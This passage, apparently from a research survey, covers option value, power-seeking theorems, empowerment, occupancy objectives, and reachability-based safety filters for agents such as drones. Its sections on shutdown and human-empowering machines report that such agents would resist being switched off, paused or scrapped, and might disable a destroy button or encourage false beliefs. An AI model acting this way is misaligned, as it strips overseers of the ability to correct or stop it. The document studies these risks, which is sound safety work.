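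Economists use "option value" for two quantities that differ when waiting has a cost. If waiting costs 2, the information is still worth 3 to an owner who waits, but waiting is worth only 1 more than selling. Fisher treated the two quantities as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them, calling the first the value of learning conditional on preservation and the second the net value of preservation. An agent deciding whether to wait needs the net value of preservation because it accounts for the cost of waiting.

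An agent that may not live to use an option has less reason to keep it open. If the drone has a 25% chance of being wrecked during the month, waiting is worth 0.75 × 13 = 9.75, which is less than the 10 from selling today, so the owner should sell. Waiting is better only if the risk is below 3/13, or about 23%.

The case for holding back is also less general when the decision is how much to commit rather than whether to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails for decision-makers who strongly dislike uneven benefits over time, though it holds if information is worth more to those with more flexibility.

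### Larger menus and uncertain tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who may be unsure what they will want later, whereas the drone's owner was unsure about the world.

Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant today for tomorrow evening. The diner will value their favourite dish at 10 and the other at 4, but won't know until tomorrow whether the favourite is fish or curry, which are equally likely. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. A diner who already knows that the favourite will be fish values the fish restaurant and the one with both dishes equally, at 10, so having curry on the menu adds nothing.

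Kreps's theorem runs in the opposite direction, from choices to beliefs. It concerns people who consider every menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. If they also meet a consistency condition, they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu is then:

value of menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × value of the best item under it)

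Someone with only one possible taste values a menu as much as its best item, however long the menu is. A diner with several possible tastes can have a reason to prefer a longer menu, whether or not the diner can die.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theorem to people who sometimes want fewer options, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant without desserts. An agent that can lose its integrity may also be better off with fewer options. If a drone's autopilot occasionally misreads a storm as clear sky, the drone will last longer if its designer locks out flights in high winds.

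### POWER, an average over many goals

Designers may also be uncertain about what goal a machine will have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure what a state is worth to an agent with an unknown goal. The POWER of a state s is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result the agent could get from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

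Here V*(s) is the discounted total reward under the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the remainder into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A wrecked drone collects the same reward r for ever, so V* is r/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to the average of r, which is 1/2. A drone that can either stay at its depot or move to a second one and stay there gets the larger of two such rewards, which averages 2/3. With n places to settle, each one step away, the average is n/(n + 1), so a second option adds 0.17 and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. The wreck scores 1/2 instead of 0 because a random reward function is as likely to assign its highest reward to the wreck as to any other single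 state.

This calculation is the same as the diner's, with reward functions in place of tastes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the connection exact for an agent that must start acting before it learns its goal. The agent's prospects depend on its average reward in the meantime and on the POWER of the state it is in when it learns the goal. Suppose a drone will learn its goal tomorrow and then have 10 days left. Being at the depot, where it has a choice, instead of at a dead end is worth 10 × (2/3 − 1/2), or about 1.7 points, so the drone should give up at most that much today to get there. If both places had equal POWER, only today's reward would matter.

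Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about what the best policies have in common. They shuffle which states get which rewards, and say that a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function they start from, at least as many shuffles count for it as against it. For most reward functions, a state has at least as much POWER as another if it offers a copy of all the other's options, perhaps with extra ones. Policies that maximise long-run average reward also tend not to end up in any given terminal state when the agent could settle in several other places.

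The second result can be illustrated with a drone that can settle in one of three states, as a wreck, at depot A or at depot B. If each goal assigns the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these states in a different order, there are six possible goals. The wreck has the reward of 3 in two of them and a depot has it in the other four, so survival is the best policy for four of the six goals. With 999 depots, it would be best for 999 of every 1,000 goals.

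An action that leads to more POWER can still be the worse choice for most goals. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the first of two actions leads towards three places to settle, and the second towards only two of those three. The first leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because it is the quicker route whenever one of its two places is the best of the three. POWER also assumes that the agent can find its options. Turner and colleagues point out that you don't have the power to win the lottery, even though some policy has you buy the winning ticket.

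### An agent with one known goal

Now suppose the designer knows that the drone's reward is 3 as a wreck, 2 at depot A and 1 at depot B. The best policy is to crash. If the reward of 3 is at depot A instead, the drone should fly there and stay, and it loses nothing if depot B closes. The theorems cover a single reward function only through its permutations, which are the six ways to assign these rewards to the three outcomes, and five of the six describe drones with other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them.

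The theorems can still inform a designer who doesn't know which goal training will produce. Thorstad replies that training doesn't produce goals by shuffling values among outcomes. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was never close to having those two values swapped. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think one that avoids harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also note that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

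The count of shuffles also depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the drone can crash in ten places and the model lists each as a separate state, the best of the twelve resting places is a wreck in 10 out of 12 shuffles. Thorstad's version replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions would then favour entering. Either designers could lure dangerous agents into Dreamland, or the number of states is a poor guide to where a sensible agent will go. The second seems far more plausible.

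An agent with a known goal benefits from resources that help with any goal. If a larger battery raises a drone's chance of reaching each of two depots from 80% to 95%, a drone bound for depot A gains 15 percentage points, and it would gain just as much if depot B did not exist.

### Other agents' options

Christov-Moore and colleagues extend their argument to care for others. Other agents can widen or narrow the range of futures an agent can reach, so an agent that depends on its neighbours has a reason to keep them working. If two drones share a charging station, both are worse off when one of them can no longer maintain it.

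That reason holds only while the dependence lasts. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so willing to defer that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the order. But among agents who want different things and won't defer, one agent's power is at least partly another's loss. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could observe a partner's condition helped only after the experimenters made that condition part of the agents' own drive. They read this as support for extending the self to include others, but it also suggests that care had to be built in. They also accept that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down.

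### Surprises that nobody can list

An agent that can die and still has work to do has a reason to survive and to keep its escape routes open. It has a reason to keep many other options open only if it is uncertain about its goals or its world and might learn something before it commits.

Christov-Moore and colleagues would probably answer that a mortal agent in the physical world always has that uncertainty, because they describe it as living in a large world full of "unknown unknowns", where it can't list in advance everything that may threaten it. The economists' theory can account for such threats. Dekel and colleagues note that Kreps later reinterpreted the menu model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and Nehring (1999) likewise traces a preference for flexibility to surprises that people expect but can't name. A hiker who packs some cord with no particular use in mind is acting on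 this preference.

This is a good reason to think spare options have value, but it doesn't settle how much an agent should give up for them. If the survey company has only a 5% chance of offering 16, waiting is worth 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.3, so the owner should accept a delay cost of at most 0.3. Nobody can do this calculation for a danger they haven't thought of, because they have no probability to use. A designer can still reasonably have a drone land with a fifth of its charge unused, because the reserve sacrifices little and would help against many kinds of unforeseen trouble. The same uncertainty would not justify keeping the drone fully charged in its hangar so that every destination stays in range, because it would never deliver a parcel.

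## Using empowerment or occupancy as the objective

A designer may want a drone to keep its options open without knowing what it will need them for. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures those options as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. The more recent maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the variety of what it does over its life. Both give a dead agent a score of zero, without a separate penalty for death. But the designer still has to choose how far ahead the agent looks, and an agent that doesn't look far enough will risk its life for more options in the short term.

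### Counting outcomes in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write the definition for an agent in a given state as:

empowerment(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

- r is the present state of the world.
- A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions that it fixes in advance.
- S is what the agent's sensors show after the last action.
- p(a) is the probability of choosing each action or sequence a.
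- I(A; S | r) is the mutual information between A and S, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), both calculated in state r.
- H(S) is the entropy of the observation, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which measures how uncertain it is beforehand. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

"Max" means that the calculation uses the action probabilities that convey the most information. This maximum is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions through the world to its sensors. The agent doesn't have to act with those probabilities. It uses the capacity to measure what it could do from each state, then heads for states where the capacity is high.

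In a deterministic world, each action has one result, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all possible observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose an agent on a large grid can move one cell north, east, south or west, or stay where it is, and its sensors show its position.

| Position | Steps ahead | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
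|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Open ground | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a one-cell pit | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Beside a one-cell pit | 2 | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Dead in the pit | any number | 1 | 0 bits |

When the agent is beside the pit, the only cell it can no longer reach in two steps is the one directly beyond the pit, because the only two-step route there crosses the pit. Falling in still counts as one of the 12 outcomes. It also counts as one of the five outcomes after a single step, so one-step empowerment is the same beside the pit as on open ground, even though the agent is one move from death.

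A longer look-ahead makes the pit matter even less. In five steps, the agent has time to walk around the pit, so it can reach 59 cells from beside it and 61 from open ground, a difference of only 0.05 bits of empowerment. This small difference is reasonable for an agent that never slips, because it can always avoid the pit and will choose to, since its empowerment there would be zero.

In the first test of the idea, a maze of 10 × 10 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). High-scoring cells also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so the local measure was a fair guide to how central a cell was. Salge and colleagues warn that this can't hold everywhere, because the world may change completely just beyond the agent's horizon. With a much longer horizon of 100 steps, however, the agent could get from any cell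 to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box that the agent could push on an open grid. Empowerment was highest near the box when the agent could see it, but the box made no difference when the agent couldn't. By the same rule, a drone that has lost all its sensors has zero empowerment, the same as a wrecked drone, even if it can still fly perfectly.

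Empowerment can be as misleading when an agent senses too much as when it senses too little. If an agent could observe a record of its own past moves, every sequence of moves would count as a separate outcome. Its two-step empowerment would then be log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, everywhere on the grid. Even an agent walled into a single cell would get this score, because failed attempts to move would count too. A designer therefore has to restrict the measure to observations that matter, such as position or charge, which requires some of the judgement that empowerment seemed to make unnecessary.

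### Computing and approximating empowerment

If an agent's actions can fail, counting the outcomes it can reach is not enough to measure its empowerment. For example, a drone might have a "stay" command that always works and an "advance" command that works half the time. Empowerment is then usually computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

1. Give both commands a probability of 50%. The drone then ends up in its original place 75% of the time.
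2. Score each command by how far its own outcomes depart from this overall pattern, measured as relative entropy. "Stay" scores 0.415 bits and "advance" 0.208.
3. Multiply each command's probability by 2 raised to the power of its score, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. "Stay" rises to 54% and "advance" falls to 46%.
4. Repeat until the scores stop changing. "Stay" settles at 60%, both commands score 0.322 bits, and this is the drone's empowerment.

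Two reliable commands would be worth 1 bit, so the unreliable one costs the drone about two-thirds of its influence.

The computation required grows quickly with the horizon. An agent with five possible moves has about 9.8 million ten-move sequences, but they lead to only 221 different cells. For deterministic worlds, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) therefore tries a random sample of sequences and counts the different endpoints. If there are ten endpoints and a random sequence is equally likely to reach each, 20 sequences find about 8.8 of them on average. If 91% of sequences lead to one endpoint and 1% to each of the other nine, 20 sequences find only about 2.6, which gives an estimate of about 1.4 bits when the true value is 3.3. Sampling therefore undervalues an escape route that only a few sequences reach, such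 as a narrow gap in a wall.

Agents used the method in a simulated block world inspired by Minecraft, where they could change their surroundings. Agents with different bodies left different structures behind. When an agent faced a hazard, it first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible to itself.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, used neural networks instead. One network predicted the next observation from the current one, and a second also took the agent's action into account. The agent received a bonus when the second network predicted better than the first, which indicated that the action had affected the next observation. They added this bonus to the ordinary reward in small grid worlds that gave rewards only at the end of a task.

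| Average training steps before success | No bonus | Empowerment bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| Find a key and open a door | 2.8 million | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Fetch a key to reach a ball | 250,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs, with each failure counted as ten million steps. The empowerment bonus helped greatly in the first task and slightly in the third, while the differences in the second were not statistically significant. Nothing in these tasks could kill the agent, so the experiment provides evidence about exploration but not survival.

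### How the average comes back

Although empowerment contains no reward, using it as the objective still requires choosing which average to maximise if the agent can die by accident.

Suppose one position offers 32 distinguishable outcomes, or 5 bits of empowerment, but carries a 10% chance of death in each period, whatever the agent does. Another is safe but offers only eight outcomes, or 3 bits. After one period in the risky position, the agent's expected empowerment is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 bits. An agent that compares expected empowerment for the next period therefore chooses the risky position, and would do so at any risk of death below 40%.

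The ranking changes if the agent adds up expected empowerment over its life. After T periods, the total is 45 × (1 − 0.9^T) bits for the risky position and 3T bits for the safe one.

- After 9 periods: 27.6 bits for the risky position, 27 for the safe one
- After 10 periods: 29.3 bits for the risky position, 30 for the safe one

The risky total never exceeds 45 bits, while the safe total grows without limit. If the agent discounts later periods, the safe position is better at any discount factor above about 0.83. The delivery robot's choice of route depended on its horizon in the same way.

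Measuring empowerment over more steps doesn't remove the choice. If the agent's actions don't affect its risk of accidental death, n-step empowerment equals the chance of surviving n steps times the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Suppose an agent can live in an open field, where it has five moves but storms have a 10% chance of killing it at each step, or in a safe corridor, where it can only move left, right or stay.

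| Steps ahead | Field without storms | Chance of surviving the storms | Field with storms | Safe corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 90% | 2.09 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 3.70 bits | 81% | 3.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 5.93 bits | 59% | 3.50 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 6 | 6.41 bits | 53% | 3.41 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 20 | 9.72 bits | 12% | 1.18 bits | 5.36 bits |

An agent goes to the field if it looks five steps ahead and to the corridor if it looks six. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions, and they recommend long horizons at several scales. That is sensible advice for an agent that can die, but long horizons take a lot of computation, and in a small world they give every living state similar empowerment.

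### Occupying as many paths as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a different objective. On their account, an agent doesn't move around in order to find food. It finds food in order to keep moving around. Its goal is to take as many different paths through actions and states as it can, and the value of a state s is:

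V(s) = expected sum over t of γ^t × [α × H(A | s_t) + β × H(S′ | s_t, a_t)]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the agent's action, and γ is the discount factor. H(A | s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is large if it picks freely among many actions. H(S′ | s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, which is large if the world is unpredictable. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a free choice among five moves has an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61, per step.

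A dead agent can only stay dead, so it has one action and one next state. Both entropies are zero at this and every later step, so death has a value of zero. An agent that can choose freely among five moves forever has a value of 1.61/(1 − γ), or 161 at a discount factor of 0.99, and it loses all of this when it dies.

How carefully the agent avoids death depends on its horizon. With α at 1 and β at 0, the best policy takes each move with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where γ is the discount factor and V is the value of the state the move leads to. If the agent stands beside the pit and its other four moves lead to states as good as open ground, it steps into the pit about one time in 21 at a discount factor of 0.5, one in 2,500 at 0.8, and one in 8 million at 0.9. The probability never reaches zero, because even a fatal step adds a little variety to the agent's actions.

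The main experiment compared three agents in a grid of four rooms, with a small food source in one corner of each room. Every agent had nine moves, including standing still, could store up to 100 units of energy, and lost one unit per step. An agent that ran out of energy could no longer move. The occupancy agent maximised the variety of its actions. The second maximised food but sometimes moved at random, and the third always moved at random.

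In episodes of 50,000 steps, with food worth 10 units, the occupancy agent visited all four rooms. It covered every location unless the food was worth too little to support long trips. When its energy was low, it stopped wandering and went almost straight to the nearest food. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time beside one food source, and the random walker died before visiting much of the grid.

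This shows that an agent can feed itself without any reward for eating. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues adjusted the food-seeker's random moves until both agents lived equally long, so the result does not show that the occupancy agent survives better. Comparing the agents on grid coverage also favours the occupancy agent, because coverage is close to what it maximises and unrelated to the food-seeker's objective.

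In a second test, agents had to balance a pole on a cart, and died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of the track. An agent rewarded for each step it stayed alive kept the pole close to upright, the safest position. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side. A designer who mainly wants a machine to last should prefer the first agent's behaviour.

The weight β adds a further risk, because an agent with β above zero values unpredictable results, including uncertainty about whether it will survive the next step. With β at 1, a 10% chance of death adds about 0.33 to that step's score, a fifth of what a free choice among five moves adds. When the cart's controls were unreliable on one half of the track, agents with a higher β spent more time there, and in some settings their life expectancy fell significantly. But in the four rooms, agents that looked far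 enough ahead avoided a room where their moves had random results, because they couldn't rely on getting food from there.

### The dispute between the two measures

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make two criticisms of empowerment. The first is that empowerment agents usually move to the accessible state with the highest score and stay near it. In the four-room environment, one went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and in the cart-pole task, one held the pole upright. This behaviour is a weakness only if variety is valuable in itself or the agent still has something to learn. It may be a strength in a drone that should survive until someone gives it a task.

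The second criticism is that the mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states is not the sum of the values for single steps. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, so an occupancy agent can plan with the standard methods for adding up rewards. A designer can still treat empowerment as a reward and add it up over time, as in the example with 5 and 3 bits, but the total is not the empowerment of the agent's whole life.

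Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, raises a deeper objection to the occupancy principle, whose models treat death as a state in which nothing varies any more. Physically, death is closer to the reverse, because the boundary between agent and surroundings breaks down and the parts disperse into a more disordered state. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an agent that seeks as much entropy as possible. It is unattractive in the models only because the modeller has decided in advance which part of the world is the agent and which variables are its actions.

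Suppose a crash scatters ten different fragments of a drone at random over 100 squares of ground, and the model's state includes their positions. The entropy of the crash is 10 × ln 100, or about 46, which equals the entropy of about 29 steps of free choice among five moves. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, staying alive forever is worth only 32, so the objective favours crashing. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth 161, so the objective favours flying on.

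The objection is weaker when β is zero, which Kiefer notes was the default in the experiments. The fragments then add nothing, because only the agent's own choices count. Someone still has to define which choices are the agent's, but a drone's designer can do this fairly easily, knowing which motors its program controls. Kiefer's argument is a stronger objection to occupancy as a theory of why living things avoid death, because that theory assumes the distinction between self and world that living things have to maintain.

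### Drives with a set point

Homeostasis is a more modest objective. A living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities within a range it can survive, and a homeostatic learning program earns reward for bringing such quantities closer to their set points. Suppose a drone's set point is an 80% charge, and it gains a point for each percentage point it moves toward that level and loses one for each it moves away. Charging from 30% to 60% earns 30 points, and a flight that drains the battery from 80% to 50% loses 30. Charging from 80% to 100% loses 20, so this objective, unlike empowerment, has a point at which the agent has enough. The lost reward also warns the drone while it can still act, unlike a penalty on impact. But the designer has to choose the quantities. A drone with a set point only for charge would not respond to a chipped rotor, and with no other goal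 it would never leave its charger. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore combine the two objectives, using homeostasis to keep the agent in working order and empowerment to protect its ability to remain so.

### When someone wants to switch the agent off

An agent with any of these objectives loses value by being switched off. An occupancy agent with five free moves and a discount factor of 0.99 would lose its entire value of 161 if it were shut down permanently, and about 15 if it were paused for ten steps and could do nothing during them. Nothing in the objective compensates for these losses, so the agent has a reason to prevent both the shutdown and the pause.

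Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that such agents might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned how harmful irreversible events are to become cautious about drastic actions. This caution could help in many situations, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist its owner's decision to scrap it, since that is irreversible from the agent's point of view. Two parties can also share a priority such as survival and still disagree about who should survive.

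### Helping one person at another's expense

A designer can avoid some of this by having a machine maximise a person's options instead of its own. The machine then doesn't need to know what the person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a second person is nearby.

Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on 5 × 5 grids containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. One version of the assistant learned to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Neither version took the bystander into account. The researchers then measured how much the bystander's actions influenced later states, assuming everyone behaved as they normally would. They counted the bystander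 as disempowered if this influence was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: assistant raises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
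| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 random layouts. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it froze the bystander whenever the user was near.

In the last row, the assistant that had more information about the user's wishes surprisingly did far more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements. If they are right, a different model of the bystander might change the low figure of 27%.

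The results also depend on the choice of baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline, an assistant acting at random, would sometimes have moved the box. The measure doesn't distinguish between failing to free someone and trapping them, though many people would.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the number of goals the user reached, so someone still has to decide how to weigh the bystander's options against the user's goals.

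### An objective built on people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, address this weighting directly. They replace information with the ability to achieve goals, and build up the objective in stages:

- C(g) is the probability that a person achieves a possible goal g, discounted for delay.
- The person's power is I = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals, where ζ is greater than 1 and they suggest 2.
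- The group's power is P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people, where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.

Further formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, in a way that penalises temporary losses of power and risk.

With ζ at 2, a person who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. A person with only a 50% chance at each of the four has 0 bits, because the formula gives more weight to reliable options. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, their combined power is about −0.09. If two people have 1 bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for the other falling to 0 bits.

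The measure also allows for human error. Suppose a person is 19 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one, so they choose correctly 95% of the time from two options, 53% from 18 and 16% from 100. Their power is about 0.9 bits with two options, 2.3 with 18 and 1.4 with 100, so the machine should offer about 18, whereas a machine that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many as it could.

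The machine also has a reason to check its instructions if people can make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. The best policy is then to ask for confirmation once, which by the paper's formula raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%. Asking a second time would lower that chance slightly, because the person might also make a mistake when confirming.

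The machine has no drive to survive for its own sake, but Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect itself. In their analysis, it usually leaves a pause button working unless pausing would be too frequent or would take too much power away from the people who rely on it. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because those people would then lose its help permanently. Basing the machine's objective on people's options instead of its own therefore weakens its resistance to being paused but not to being destroyed.

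They also list less welcome possibilities. The machine might encourage false beliefs about other people if those beliefs helped everyone coordinate, or make discoveries that only it could use. Their conclusions come from simple mathematical models and informal reasoning, and have not yet been tested in experiments.

### From self-maintenance to care

An agent that depends on its neighbours has a reason to keep them working, but Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that its care for itself can also extend to others. An agent that is part of the world has no fixed boundary between itself and everything else. It learns to treat as its own whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with, such as its arm. It can also learn to treat a dependable partner this way, and may then protect the partner's future options along with its own.

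In one of the occupancy experiments, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet, and the pet's position was part of the state the agent observed. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at 0 and almost all the time with β at 1, when it also gave up some of its own freedom to use the lever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent gained from the pet's unpredictability, not from its welfare, and would have had the same reason to release a toy that rolled about at random.

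More direct evidence comes from homeostatic agents. In the experiment already mentioned, from Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), observing a partner's condition was not enough to make agents help. A later paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), reports the same result and concludes that homeostatic agents will help only if their own internal state is coupled to their partner's.

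A calculation shows why observation alone made no difference. Suppose each drone's discomfort is the square of its distance from its set point, and one drone is at its set point while its partner is 40 points below. If the first drone gives its partner 10 points of charge, its own discomfort rises from 0 to 100 and its partner's falls from 1,600 to 900. A drone that counts only its own discomfort won't share, however accurately it can read its partner's battery. It will share if it weights its partner's discomfort more than one-seventh as heavily as its own.

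To test whether self-maintenance alone can produce such coupling, experimenters would have to let agents learn where their own boundaries lie and see whether those boundaries come to include a partner. The 2025 study was a partial step toward this, since its agents learned to help as they became better at inferring a partner's state from outward signs. But an agent whose discomfort depends on the signs it can see might also relieve it by moving to where it can't see its partner, so the coupling would need to persist when the partner is out of view.

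## Using reachability as a constraint or a penalty

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can reach, but not which ones. A designer who cares about particular outcomes can instead use reachability, which measures whether an agent can get from one state to another, how likely it is to get there, or how quickly. A reachability constraint rules out some actions regardless of their reward, while a penalty lets the agent take them if the reward is high enough to outweigh it.

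### States from which an agent can stay safe

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can keep the agent out of forbidden states forever. If each action has one known result and the number of states is finite, a designer can find the kernel by removing the forbidden states, then repeatedly removing every state whose actions all lead to removed states, until no such states remain.

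Suppose a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover, flies out over the sea from a charger. A full battery lasts three legs of equal length, and on each leg the drone flies either further out or back.

| State | Where its actions lead | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| At the charger | Stay: at the charger. Out: 1 leg out, 2 legs of charge | Never |
| 1 leg out, 2 legs of charge | Back: at the charger. Out: 2 legs out, 1 leg of charge | Never |
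| 2 legs out, 1 leg of charge | Back: 1 leg out, no charge. Out: 3 legs out, no charge | Second pass |
| 1 leg out, no charge | Crashed | First pass |
| 3 legs out, no charge | Crashed | First pass |
| Crashed | Crashed | At the start |

The third pass removes nothing, so the kernel consists of the charger and the state one leg out with two legs of charge. The drone still has a third of its charge and flies normally when it is two legs out, but it has already lost its integrity.

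The designer can keep the drone in the kernel by forbidding only one action, flying out a second leg. Engineers often enforce such a rule with a safety filter, a program that allows the agent's chosen action if the next state is in the kernel and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The agent can pursue any reward within those limits. The rule doesn't weaken when the crash is a thousand steps away, as a discounted penalty on impact would.

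Eliminating risky actions is too strict if every useful action carries some risk. It would ground the drone with a 5% hazard per flight, as would an infinite penalty on death.

### Positions and speeds instead of a list

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles this by giving each state a number. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, write the rule for a system that moves in discrete steps as:

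V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Here l(x) is the margin of safety in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it is negative in forbidden states. The agent takes action u, which leads to state x′. V(x) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it steers as well as possible, and the kernel contains every state where V is at least zero. If the drone's margin is 1 in the air or at the charger and −1 after a crash, applying the rule repeatedly makes V negative for its states in the same order that the elimination removed them. In continuous time, the rule becomes a differential equation.

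A car driving straight at a wall shows why speed has to be part of the state. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.125 m to stop from 0.5 m/s and 1.125 m from 1.5 m/s. At 1.5 m/s and 1 m from the wall, its current margin is 1 m but its value is −0.125 m, so it is outside the kernel. Wang and colleagues computed the kernel for a model race car that could also steer, and again the safe part of the track shrank as speed rose.

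The calculation can also allow for wind or an opponent. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. Engineers used to do this once, before a mission, so the result could be out of date as soon as the wind or obstacles changed. Weekly and Bayen solved a pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds and one with four in 16 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics processor, fast enough to repeat the calculation while a robot moves.

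The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 31 points per variable has about 920,000 cells for four variables and about 890 million for six. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit of grid methods at five or six variables. A kernel computed on a finite grid may also include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), which offers a method that errs towards caution at any resolution.

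Neural networks can handle many more variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80. But a learned value function is an approximation and provides no guarantee until someone checks it. To check one in a test, Wang and colleagues simulated a million starting states for two seconds each. This could show with near certainty that at most 1% of the states labelled safe were unsafe, which is weak assurance for a vehicle that will drive for years.

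An accurate set also doesn't guarantee a safe car. In Wang and colleagues' race-car test, one method labelled unsafe states safe at a rate of only 2.4%, but its cars crashed in 27% of runs. They suspect that the filter's smoothed version of the set caused the crashes. Another method labelled safe states unsafe at a rate of 37%, yet its cars never crashed. They also got further round the track than cars using the exact set, so much of the kernel evidently didn't matter for this race.

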